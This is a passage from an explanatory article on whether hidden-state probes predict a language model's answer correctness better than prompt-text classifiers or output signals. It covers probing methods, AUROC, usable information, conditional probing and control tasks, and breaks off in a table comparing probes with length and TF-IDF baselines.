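# Do hidden-state probes predict a language model's behavior better than the prompt text or the model's own outputs?

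## Predicting a model's behavior before it writes

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before the first token appears, the network has processed the whole prompt, and each of its layers has computed a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in it. Since 2022, several groups have trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the hidden state at the end of a prompt whether the model will answer correctly, refuse, or break a required format. Because the prediction comes before the answer, an operator can send a question to a stronger model or a person without first generating a bad answer. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used probes to choose among models in this way and matched their best single model on a set of mathematics problems at up to 70% lower cost.

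A classifier can also make such a guess from the prompt text alone, for instance by learning that models often answer questions about obscure wrestlers incorrectly. The model's outputs, such as the confidence it states when asked, can help too. Probes are worth using only if they predict better than these methods, because they require access to the network's internals, which vendors of closed models rarely give. Most of the evidence is about predicting whether answers are correct, and it comes from openly downloadable models with about 1.5 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

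### One trivia question, start to finish

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) ran about 60,000 questions from TriviaQA, a public trivia dataset, through six open models. Their procedure is typical enough to serve as an example, here with Llama 3.1 8B and the question of what the four holy books of Hinduism are collectively called.

The prompt holds three worked examples, which show the model the answer format, followed by the question. The model processes all of it in one pass, producing a vector for each token at each layer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, each vector is 4,096 numbers long. The researchers save the vector at the last token of the prompt, called the *prompt-final hidden state*. Each position can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the final position has access to the entire prompt, as *PreMaQ* (2026), a study of code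 quality, points out. In a chat model, the last tokens are formatting marks that follow the question and open the assistant's turn, and Lugoloobi and colleagues tune which of them to use. *FactCheckmate* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the vectors of all prompt tokens, because on Llama 3 8B its classifier reached 75.9% accuracy with the average and 71.0% with the last token alone.

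Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues then have the model answer at a sampling temperature of zero, so it picks its most probable token at every step. They compare the answer with the reference ("the Vedas") and record a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it isn't. This grade is the *behavior label*. It depends on the model as well as the question, since another model may get a different grade on the same prompt.

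Repeating this over thousands of questions yields thousands of pairs of vector and grade, and the probe learns from those. The version in *No Answer Needed* is about as simple as a classifier can be. Take the average vector of the questions the model got right, μ₁, and the average of those it got wrong, μ₀. The difference w = μ₁ − μ₀ is a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space. With m as the midpoint between the two averages, a new question with hidden state h gets the score

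score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖,

which is how far h lies toward the "right" side along that direction. Other groups fit a logistic regression, which learns one weight for each number in the vector and outputs a probability. Both are linear, and deliberately so: Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues wanted to know whether the network already lays out the information along a single direction, and a more powerful classifier could have done some of the work itself.

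To choose which layer to probe, the group set aside 10,000 questions and tried every second layer in the small models and every fourth in the large ones. Early layers did poorly, and scores levelled off around the middle of the network. The group then tested the probe on questions not used in training. Fitting the probe takes less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. Training on 160 grades gave robust performance, and 2,560 grades worked as well as the full 48,540. Nearly all the computation goes into running the model to collect its states and answers.

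Probes can be trained on labels other than a single right-or-wrong grade. Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled up to 50 answers per problem and also trained probes to predict the fraction that were right. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, predicted whether a model would decline to answer, fail to follow a format such as exactly three bullet points, or give an answer with low confidence. Their probes often needed fewer than 1,000 examples, but they failed to predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. This is hard to reconcile with other groups' success on trivia, and it suggests that results for one kind of behavior may not hold for another.

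### The rival predictors

Four of the methods compared with the probe are *text-only baselines*. Each trains on the same labels as the probe but uses no other information from the target model.

The crudest predictor based on the prompt text is its length. On the 444 programming tasks in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), the prompt's token count predicts better than chance whether the model's first program will pass its tests. A probe might therefore do well merely by picking up prompt length from the hidden state.

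TF-IDF represents the prompt as word counts, with more weight on words that are rare across the dataset. A linear classifier trained on these weighted counts can learn to associate "integral" with failure and "capital" with success, but it ignores word order.

A text embedding is a vector that a separate model computes to summarize a text. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model to convert each question into a vector of 3,072 numbers, then trained both a logistic regression and a set of decision trees on these vectors. This setup closely resembles a probe, except that the vector comes from a model that doesn't answer the question.

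A fine-tuned text classifier is a pretrained language model whose weights have been adjusted on prompts paired with labels. The traditional starting point is BERT, a small model that Google released in 2018, but newer studies use larger models. *Scout Before You Route* (2026), which studies how to choose a model for each prompt, compares its method with several others, including a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B, which is as large as many of the models that probe studies examine, so a text-only classifier can still require substantial compute.

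The remaining three rivals come from the target model's outputs. At the end of the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *First-token probability* is a summary of these probabilities, such as the largest one or their entropy (how evenly the probability spreads over the options). This works for multiple-choice questions because the first token can be the answer's letter. For the question about the Hindu books, the first token may well be "The", and a high probability on "The" is little evidence that the model will name the Vedas.

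To measure *verbalized confidence*, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ask each model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is to answer correctly. *Sampling consistency* is how often a model's answers agree when it answers the same prompt several times with some randomness. If nine answers in ten are "the Vedas", the score is 0.9. This method requires a way to decide when two differently worded answers match, but it doesn't require a reference answer, so it cannot catch a mistake that the model repeats every time.

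| Predictor | Access needed | Labeled data needed | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the prompt-final hidden state | Internal activations of the target model | A few hundred to a few thousand graded prompts | One pass of the target model over the prompt; the probe itself costs almost nothing |
| Prompt length | Prompt text | Very little, since there is one number to fit | Practically none |
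| TF-IDF | Prompt text | Enough to fit a weight for each word | Practically none |
| Text embedding | Prompt text and an embedding model | Enough to fit a weight for each number in the embedding | One pass of the embedding model |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | Prompt text and a pretrained model | Enough to adjust a whole network | One pass of the classifier |
| First-token probability | Next-token probabilities, which some vendors expose | None for ranking prompts | One pass of the target model over the prompt |
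| Verbalized confidence | Text output only | None | One extra short reply |
| Sampling consistency | Text output only | None | Several full answers, plus the work of matching them |

If the target model is going to answer anyway, it has to process the prompt, so a probe adds almost no computation. Alnuhait and colleagues timed their classifier together with a step that corrects the hidden state, and the two added about 3 seconds to runs of 400 prompts that took roughly 260 seconds. If the aim is to avoid running the target model at all, a small text classifier has the advantage. Sampling takes by far the most computation and, like stated confidence, requires the model to write something before a prediction can be made.

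### Scoring the predictions

Most studies compare predictors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a model answers six prompts, four of them correctly. A probe has given the four it answers correctly scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the other two 0.7 and 0.2. Pairing each correctly answered prompt with each wrongly answered one makes eight pairs. The prompts at 0.9 and 0.8 scored higher than both wrongly answered ones, which accounts for four pairs. Those at 0.6 and 0.4 scored higher than only the one at 0.2, which adds two. The correctly answered prompt therefore scored higher in six of the eight pairs, an AUROC of 0.75.

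On the same six prompts, accuracy does not distinguish the probe from a predictor that ignores its input and always forecasts that the model will answer correctly. With a cutoff at 0.5, the probe is right about four of the six (67%), misjudging the prompts it scored 0.4 and 0.7. The constant predictor is also right about four. Its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives every prompt the same score, so all eight pairs are ties, and a tie counts as half a win.

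Real datasets are often far more lopsided than this. In the experiments of Lugoloobi and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter coding model solved 14% of its programming problems, while a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model on its highest setting solved 92% of its mathematics problems. Always predicting failure for the coding model and success for the reasoning model would be 86% and 92% accurate, without reading any prompts. Alnuhait and colleagues, who report accuracy, avoid this problem by selecting roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

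AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. Halving every score would turn a 90% forecast into 45% but leave the AUROC unchanged. The order may be enough for choosing which prompts to send elsewhere, but it is not enough for telling a user how far to trust an answer.

### P(IK) and assessors

The idea of predicting success from the question alone has two origins, both in 2022. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training set received 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They added an extra output to the network and trained it to predict these labels,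 using only the last token of the prompt. They also tried training the model to state its confidence as a percentage in words, but dropped this after early experiments showed no major gain.

On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864. With no training on arithmetic, the same classifier still ranked arithmetic problems well (AUROC 0.928), but its probabilities were poor, with a mean squared error of 0.194. That error fell to 0.042 once Kadavath and colleagues added arithmetic and other tasks to the training data. They trained the entire network along with the new output, so training could add information to the hidden state, whereas later probes on frozen models can only use information already there.

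The other line of work began without using the network's internals. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, proposed that every deployed AI system should come with an "assessor", a separate model that learns from past test results to estimate the probability of a given result from descriptions of the system and the problem. Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, built the first assessors for language models. Their tasks were spreadsheet jobs such as reformatting dates, and the assessor received simple features such as whether a text contains digits or an @ sign, plus the size of the model and the number of worked examples in the prompt. It reached an AUROC of 0.916 without running GPT-3 on the problem being assessed, close to the 0.929 from GPT-3's own output probabilities. Some of that score probably reflects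 the number of worked examples, since the largest GPT-3 went from 56% accuracy with one example to almost 90% with ten. Even so, *100 instances is all you need* (2024) cites this work as showing that an assessor can screen out almost half of a large model's failures in advance.

### Knowing the answer or recognizing a hard question

If an assessor can do that from digits and @ signs, a successful probe may be doing something similar with better features. Kadavath and colleagues recognized this problem at the start, conceding in a footnote that their model could be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer itself. Their follow-up test with two differently trained models found only slight evidence that the models were learning what they themselves knew.

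Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, distinguish two kinds of information. A hidden state contains *question information*, such as the topic, format and general difficulty, which any capable reader could extract from the prompt. It may also contain *model-specific information*, such as whether this particular network has stored the fact. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a probe that detects only the topic will appear to detect what the model doesn't know. Yes-or-no questions offer another shortcut, since guessing gets half of them right. In some datasets, the labels don't depend on the model at all. Seo and colleagues cite one that labels questions "unanswerable" if they are philosophical or subjective, such as whether you like going to the mountains.

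Some of the evidence for self-knowledge is weaker than it looks. Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When they put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, rose from 18% to 78%. But any reader of the prompt could see that it contained the answer. Alnuhait and colleagues tried to rule out question difficulty as an explanation by training their classifier on the word vectors that enter the network, before any layer has combined them. On medical questions it reached 52.3%, barely above guessing, and they concluded that difficulty plays no part. That conclusion doesn't follow, because difficulty depends on how the words fit together. An average of separate word vectors mostly loses this information, but deeper layers could work it out from the prompt.

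Researchers still disagree about what probes detect. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues argue that the hidden state contains a signal of the model's own competence, because their probe, trained on trivia, also works on other factual subjects. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) takes the opposite view because models in its experiments predicted their own correctness no better than another model did, though its main test fine-tuned whole models and showed them the finished answer. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) find some support for both views, depending on the kind of task.

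The disagreement is over whether probes use information about the model as well as the question. It isn't over whether hidden states contain more than the prompt, since the network computes them from it. For example, two questions might ask for the birth years of two equally obscure painters when the model has stored only one of the dates. Question information gives the same forecast for both, so a probe that reliably tells them apart must be using something about the model.

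## What beating a baseline can and cannot prove

With fixed weights, the hidden state is a function of the prompt and cannot contain more information than the prompt does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this fact against an earlier generation of probes, which predicted grammatical labels such as noun or verb from the hidden states of BERT. They started from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory: processing can destroy information but never create it. Write X for the prompt, h(X) for the hidden state and Y for the grade that the model's answer will get. Then

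I(h(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

The last-token state doesn't seem to lose any information about the prompt either. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard transformer, two different prompts almost surely produce different last-token states, and that training preserves this property. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions at any layer of Llama 3 and Qwen models in full precision or with 8-bit activations, but a modest number when activations are rounded more coarsely, to 4 bits.

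A classifier with unlimited computing power would therefore do equally well with the prompt or the state. It would in fact be perfect. When a model answers at a temperature of zero, the prompt and the weights together determine the answer, and so the grade. The ideal text classifier for Llama 3.1 8B is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with the answer key attached: it takes in only text and never makes a mistake. (If the model samples its answers, the prompt determines only the probability of a correct one.)

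So if a probe beats a text classifier, the information was easier for a limited classifier to use from the hidden state than from the text. In the earlier example of two equally obscure painters, the model has stored only one painter's birth year. Processing the question may retrieve that year, which can leave a trace in the hidden state. A text classifier would have to infer which birth year the model has stored from the model's grades on other questions, and those reveal very little about either painter.

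### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a classifier can extract information, but they didn't define a measure. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had just proposed one. Its motivating example is an intercepted, encrypted message. With unlimited computation, a reader could learn as much about the sender's plans from the encrypted text as from the plain text, so the two have the same mutual information with those plans. But someone who can't break the code can learn about the plans only from the plain text.

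To capture the difference, Xu and colleagues first fix a set V of allowed predictors, for instance all logistic regressions. Each predictor f takes an input x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to every outcome y. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the input is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the set can achieve:

Hᵥ(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

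The usable information, which they call V-information, is the improvement over the best forecast without any input:

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X).

Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly. A predictor with no input does best by forecasting 50% every time, for a penalty of 1 bit per question. If an input lets the predictor accurately forecast 80% for one half of the questions and 20% for the other, the average penalty falls to 0.72 bits, so the input contains 0.28 bits of usable information per question.

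If V includes every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, and the prompt and hidden state contain equal amounts. With a smaller V, processing can increase usable information, as decrypting a message or running a prompt through a transformer does. Processing can also hide information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation may encode Y in a highly nonlinear form, so that its mutual information with Y is high but a simple predictor can use little of it. A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the state is uninformative.

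The result of a comparison depends on the classifiers as much as on their inputs. A logistic regression on hidden states differs from one on TF-IDF features only in its input, but a linear probe and a fine-tuned text classifier differ in both input and classifier. Their scores show which combination of input and classifier works better, which may be all an operator needs to know, but they don't measure what the hidden state contains. A probe's win is also specific to the text classifier it was compared with and the number of grades that classifier was trained on. A larger classifier, or ten times as many grades, might reverse the result.

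### Why first-token probability should never win

The comparison with first-token probabilities is different, because here one predictor's input is a function of the other's. At the end of the prompt, the model computes

p = softmax(W · norm(h)),

where h is the final-layer state at the last token, norm rescales it, W is a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to 1. As Nikolaou and colleagues note, the last-token state alone drives this prediction. The largest probability, the entropy and any other summary of p are therefore functions of h. An ideal probe on h could compute p and use it, so it cannot do worse than a predictor that starts from p.

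Actual probes can do worse than the first-token method. The largest probability is not a linear function of h, so a linear probe can at best approximate it. A probe with hidden layers could represent the calculation, but it would have to learn the relevant parts of W, which has about 128,000 rows in Llama 3, from a few thousand grades. The first-token method uses W directly and doesn't have to learn it.

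Pimentel and colleagues had the same problem with BERT. Its state for a word identifies the word, so in theory it is at least as informative about part of speech as fastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context. Yet in six of eleven languages they estimated that BERT was less informative than fastText, by as much as 4.2% of the total uncertainty in Turkish, even though they trained 50 probes per estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data. They attributed this to finite training data. By the same reasoning, if a final-layer probe predicts less accurately than first-token probability, the cause is how the researchers trained the probe or which kind they chose. They can easily fix this by adding the first-token probability to the probe's inputs.

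The full list of output probabilities may, in principle, be as informative as the hidden state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that different prompts almost surely produce different output distributions too. Researchers lose information when they reduce the distribution to one number, such as its highest probability.

Both predictors must also use the same prompt. In one of their methods, Seo and colleagues instruct the model to answer in one word before they measure its confidence. This instruction changes the hidden state, so the argument applies only to a probe trained on the new state.

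More importantly, the argument covers only the final layer, and many probes use a middle one. In a 32-layer model, the last token's state at layer 16 contains only what the first 16 layers have gathered from the rest of the prompt, and layers 17 to 32 can add more from the states of earlier tokens. In the question about the holy books, a later layer might bring in information from the position of "Hinduism" that the last token's state lacked at layer 16. The first-token probabilities would reflect that information, but a probe on layer 16 would not have access to it.

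In theory, a probe could overcome even this. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) states the uniqueness result for the last-token state at any layer, so a middle-layer state also identifies the prompt. But to exploit this, a probe would have to recover the whole prompt from one vector and then carry out the remaining layers' computation. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm needs the states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last one alone to future work. A middle-layer probe can therefore lose to first-token probability just because it was applied too early in the network.

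### What a text classifier learns about the model

A text-only baseline is trained on grades of the target model's answers, so it learns which topics that particular model fails on and is not a neutral measure of how hard each question is. Success rates can differ widely between topics. Seo and colleagues found that on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, Llama 3 8B's success rate in a given domain tends toward 0 or 1.

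Suppose a test set has equal numbers of science and history questions, and the model correctly answers 80% of the science questions and 20% of the history questions. A predictor that uses only the domain scores every science question 0.8 and every history question 0.2. Its AUROC depends on how it ranks a randomly chosen correctly answered question against a randomly chosen wrongly answered one. The correctly answered question comes from science with probability 0.8, and the wrongly answered one comes from history with probability 0.8.

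- Correct from science, wrong from history: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The predictor ranks these pairs correctly.
- Both from the same domain: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. These are ties, which count half, so they contribute 0.16.
- Correct from history, wrong from science: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The predictor ranks these pairs wrongly.

The AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, which many papers would report as a success. But all science questions have the same score, and so do all history questions. The AUROC within either subject is therefore 0.50, and the predictor can't be used to tell which history questions the model will get right.

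On a second model with the percentages reversed, strong in history and weak in science, the same predictor's AUROC drops to 0.20, far worse than guessing. The predictor never had access to the first model's internals, but it had learned from the grades which subjects that model was strong and weak in. A "text-only" classifier takes only text as input when it makes a prediction, but it can still depend on the model it was trained to predict.

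Scores within each domain help show whether a probe has learned more than the topic. A probe that scores 0.80 overall but 0.50 within domains has only learned to detect the topic. A score above 0.50 within domains rules out that explanation, but the probe may still be using other cues in the text. History questions, for example, vary in difficulty, and a text classifier may detect that some concern obscure people. The probe should therefore beat the text classifier within domains as well. A probe trained on another model's hidden states is a stricter baseline. Ashuach and colleagues make the comparison stricter still by scoring only questions on which the two models' grades differ.

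### Why subtraction gives no exact share

If a text classifier has an AUROC of 0.80 and a probe has 0.88, the 0.08 difference measures the model-specific contribution only if the text's contribution and the model's add up. Seo and colleagues assume this when they subtract AUROCs to separate a question-side effect from the model's awareness of its own knowledge. The two contributions don't add up in general, as an extension of the example shows.

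Suppose the hidden state also contains a signal for whether the model has stored the relevant fact. In both domains, the signal is present for 75% of the questions the model will answer correctly and 25% of those it will get wrong. This gives the following scores.

| Predictor uses | AUROC overall | AUROC within each domain | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.28 bits |
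| Stored-fact signal only | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 bits |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.40 bits |

The signal adds 0.08 to the AUROC when the baseline already uses the domain, and 0.25 when the baseline has no information. The first gain is smaller because most of the pairs can be ranked by domain alone, so the signal can only help with the 32% left tied (0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08). If researchers removed the domain differences from the test set, the signal's apparent contribution would triple, even though the model was the same.

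Measuring in bits reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. The signal provides 0.19 bits alone and 0.12 bits when added to the domain. There is no single correct answer on either scale to how much of the probe's performance comes from the signal, because the signal and the domain overlap in what they predict. The difference of 0.08 does measure how much an operator who already has the domain predictor would gain from the signal.

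### Conditional probing

In the table, the stored-fact signal alone scores 0.75, below the domain's 0.80, even though it separates questions that the domain cannot. A researcher who saw only these two scores might wrongly conclude that the hidden state adds nothing to the text.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, identified this problem in research on grammar. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a fixed word vector predicts it well. A representation that encoded only the exceptions would score worse than the word vector, yet it would contain exactly what the word vector lacks. With B for the features that the baseline uses and Perf for a predictor's score, the usual practice is to compute

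Perf(h) − Perf(B).

Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on B and h joined together, and another on B joined to a vector of zeros:

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]).

Since both probes have B, the state gets credit only for what it adds. If Perf is the negative of the average log penalty defined above, the difference estimates the conditional usable information,

Iᵥ(h → Y | B) = Hᵥ(Y | B) − Hᵥ(Y | B, h).

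In the two-domain example, this is the step from 0.28 to 0.40 bits.

The choice of method changed one of their findings. In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, plain subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word itself fades, while the part that depends on context persists. In ELMo, an older language model, the gap between the two context-sensitive layers on coarse part-of-speech tags was 0.04 bits with subtraction and 0.02 bits with conditional probing.

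To apply this to a model's behavior, let B be a text embedding of the question and h the target model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. A reliable gain would mean that h helps a classifier of the chosen kind predict the behavior better than it could from the embedding alone. But the gain might come from information about the question rather than about the target model. For example, the hidden state of an 8-billion-parameter model may encode that an integral needs an unusual substitution when the embedding does not, and this would help predict any model's failures. A gain would be harder to explain this way if B were a comparable model's hidden state.

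The joined input can also score below B alone when there are few grades, because the classifier has more numbers to weight. In theory it cannot score lower, since a classifier could always ignore h, so a lower score is another sign of limited training.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also do well by learning the task itself, with little help from structure in the hidden state. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these arbitrary tags from its training text, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. They define

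selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The probes did about equally well on real tags, but the second could have reached much of its score by memorizing words, which supports the preference for linear probes.

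Pimentel and colleagues argue against selectivity because memorizing words is a legitimate part of knowing a language, and a measure that penalizes it favors weak probes. They prefer to use the best-performing probe available. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that the control score, accuracy on random tags, dropped substantially when the probes read a network with random weights instead of a trained one. The score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so it doesn't purely measure the probe's capacity to memorize.

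The result of a control task also means something different when researchers label whole prompts instead of words. A probe can learn Hewitt and Liang's control task because the same words recur in the training and test data, but trivia questions rarely recur. If a researcher shuffles the grades among the questions, no probe can do better than an AUROC of about 0.50 on new questions, however much it has memorized. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes control tasks in this looser form, as random labels assigned to inputs.

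On unique prompts, we can learn little about selectivity from shuffled grades, but they are a good check on the experiment. A score clearly above 0.50 means something has leaked, for example because the researchers chose the layer by its score on the test questions. A closer counterpart to the original would give every question on a topic the same randomly chosen grade. If a probe did well on this task, we would know that it can memorize a list of topics, which is how the domain predictor reached 0.80.

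### Conditions of a fair test

Researchers should train the probe and its baselines on the same questions and grades, and test them on the same held-out questions. Ashuach and colleagues do this for probes on the hidden states of several models, training every probe on the target model's grades even when the hidden states come from another model. They use nested cross-validation, dividing the data into ten parts, testing on each part in turn, and tuning the classifier only within the other nine. Near-duplicate questions should stay on the same side of the split, since a classifier can otherwise score well by memorizing the grade of a nearly identical training question.

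Researchers should tune the baselines as thoroughly as the probe. If a study searches over layers, token positions and regularization strengths for its probe but runs TF-IDF with default settings, the probe may win partly because it was tuned more. Pimentel and colleagues set a reasonable example by using 50 training runs for every representation, including the baselines. The classifiers don't have to be identical, since the best settings for a 4,096-number hidden state may work poorly for a single first-token probability.

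The layer must be chosen without using the test data. If it is instead picked from 32 layers by test score, the best score will be partly luck, an advantage that a text baseline with only one version doesn't have. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoid this problem by setting aside 10,000 questions for choosing the layer. Ashuach and colleagues instead average the scores over the layers they probe, but this understates how well the best layer can do because the average includes weak early layers. The shuffled-grade control should cover the entire procedure, including layer selection, because checking only the final probe would miss a leak at an earlier step.

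Finally, the study should report a confidence interval on the difference between the two predictors' AUROCs. With 500 test questions, half of them answered correctly, a standard approximation gives an AUROC of 0.80 a margin of error of about 0.04 either way. Many differences between probes and baselines are no larger than that. But separate intervals are the wrong way to judge the difference, because both predictors are scored on the same questions and their AUROCs tend to rise or fall together when the sample is easy or hard. A paired interval accounts for this. The researcher draws 500 questions from the test set with replacement, computes the difference between the two AUROCs on that sample, and repeats this a few thousand times. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, chance in the selection of test questions is unlikely to explain the gap.

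Ashuach and colleagues use paired t-tests across their ten folds and correct for the number of comparisons. In a study with many models and datasets, a few differences would otherwise look significant by chance. However, the folds share most of their training data, so their results aren't fully independent. A t-test that assumes they are can make a small difference look more certain than it is.

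## Probes against text classifiers on correct and incorrect answers

Studies of how well a model's correctness can be predicted have compared probes with text baselines ranging from prompt length alone to a fine-tuned language model. The probes were usually more accurate, but their lead was smaller against stronger baselines, and they had no clear lead over the strongest one. Most of the studies tried only one kind of text baseline, and they used different tasks and metrics, so the sizes of the leads aren't directly comparable across studies.

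### Prompt length

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Carlo Di Cicco gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a public collection of problems with automatic tests. The model's first program passed on 40.1% of them. A linear probe on the prompt-final hidden state predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.881, while a logistic regression on the number of tokens in the prompt reached 0.657. In case the effect of length was curved, Di Cicco also tried a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network on the token count, but none beat the logistic regression. (In an earlier version of the paper, only 15.8% of first attempts passed and length scored about 0.754.)

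For each of 50 random splits of the tasks, the evaluation picks one of the last eight of the model's 36 layers by cross-validation within the training set, so the test tasks don't affect the choice. The reported margin of 0.008 is too narrow because it describes how stable the average is across splits of the same 444 tasks. A standard approximation for a sample of this size gives about 0.03. The probe's lead over length is 0.22, well above both margins.

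A probe can beat length and still be using it. To check this, Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden state, a procedure called residualization:

1. Take one of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, hⱼ, and fit a straight line on the training tasks that predicts it from the prompt's token count n: hⱼ ≈ aⱼ + bⱼn.
2. Replace the number, in both training and test tasks, with the part that the line fails to predict: rⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼn).
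3. Do the same for the other 2,559 numbers, and train the probe on the results.
4. Refit all the lines for every new split, so that the test tasks never influence them.

For example, suppose one of the numbers averages 1.0 in prompts of 300 tokens and 2.0 in prompts of 700, rising steadily in between. The line then predicts 1.5 for a prompt of 500 tokens. If the actual value is 1.9, the probe receives the difference, 0.4. For a prompt of 700 tokens with the same value, the probe receives −0.1, because 1.9 is slightly below the average for that length.

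On the training tasks, each rⱼ has zero correlation with length n. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the rⱼ, so it has no linear relationship with n either. The probe still reached 0.842.

This procedure doesn't remove curved effects of length. If one of the numbers grows with the square of the token count, subtracting a straight line leaves a U-shaped remainder that is high for very short and very long prompts. This probably matters little here, since even the flexible models scored no higher than 0.657 from length alone. Residualization can also remove too much. If long problems tend to be harder, part of the hidden state's information about difficulty rises with length, and subtracting the lines removes that part too. The drop from 0.881 to 0.842 therefore doesn't measure how much the original probe relied on length.

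The larger problem is that residualization leaves every other cue in the text. What survives includes the problem's topic, vocabulary and general difficulty, though Di Cicco describes it as "genuinely the representation's own". LiveCodeBench sorts its problems into easy, medium and hard. Suppose the 444 tasks were split evenly among the three tiers and the model passed 80%, 35% and 5% of them, which averages to the observed 40%. A predictor using only the tier would then have an AUROC of 0.85, about the same as the residualized probe. Those pass rates are invented, but the real ones would have provided a useful baseline with almost no extra work.

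### Word counts

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes, TF-IDF classifiers and length baselines on the same grades. They tuned the probe over more options than the other methods, searching every layer and several token positions at the end of the prompt and choosing the best combination on validation data. For TF-IDF, they tuned only the regularization strength. They also reduced words to their dictionary forms and dropped common ones, a standard step that removes words such as "not" and "all", which can matter in a mathematics problem.

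The table shows their results for individual datasets. MATH contains competition problems and GSM8K contains grade-school word problems. On both, the model answered each problem once, taking the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding). On LiveCodeBench, a problem counted as solved if at least one of five sampled programs passed.

| Dataset and model | Test problems | Length | TF-IDF | Probe | Probe's lead over the better baseline |
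|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 5,000 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5,000 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1,319 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,319 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 341 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 341 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
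| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 341 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 | −0.02 |

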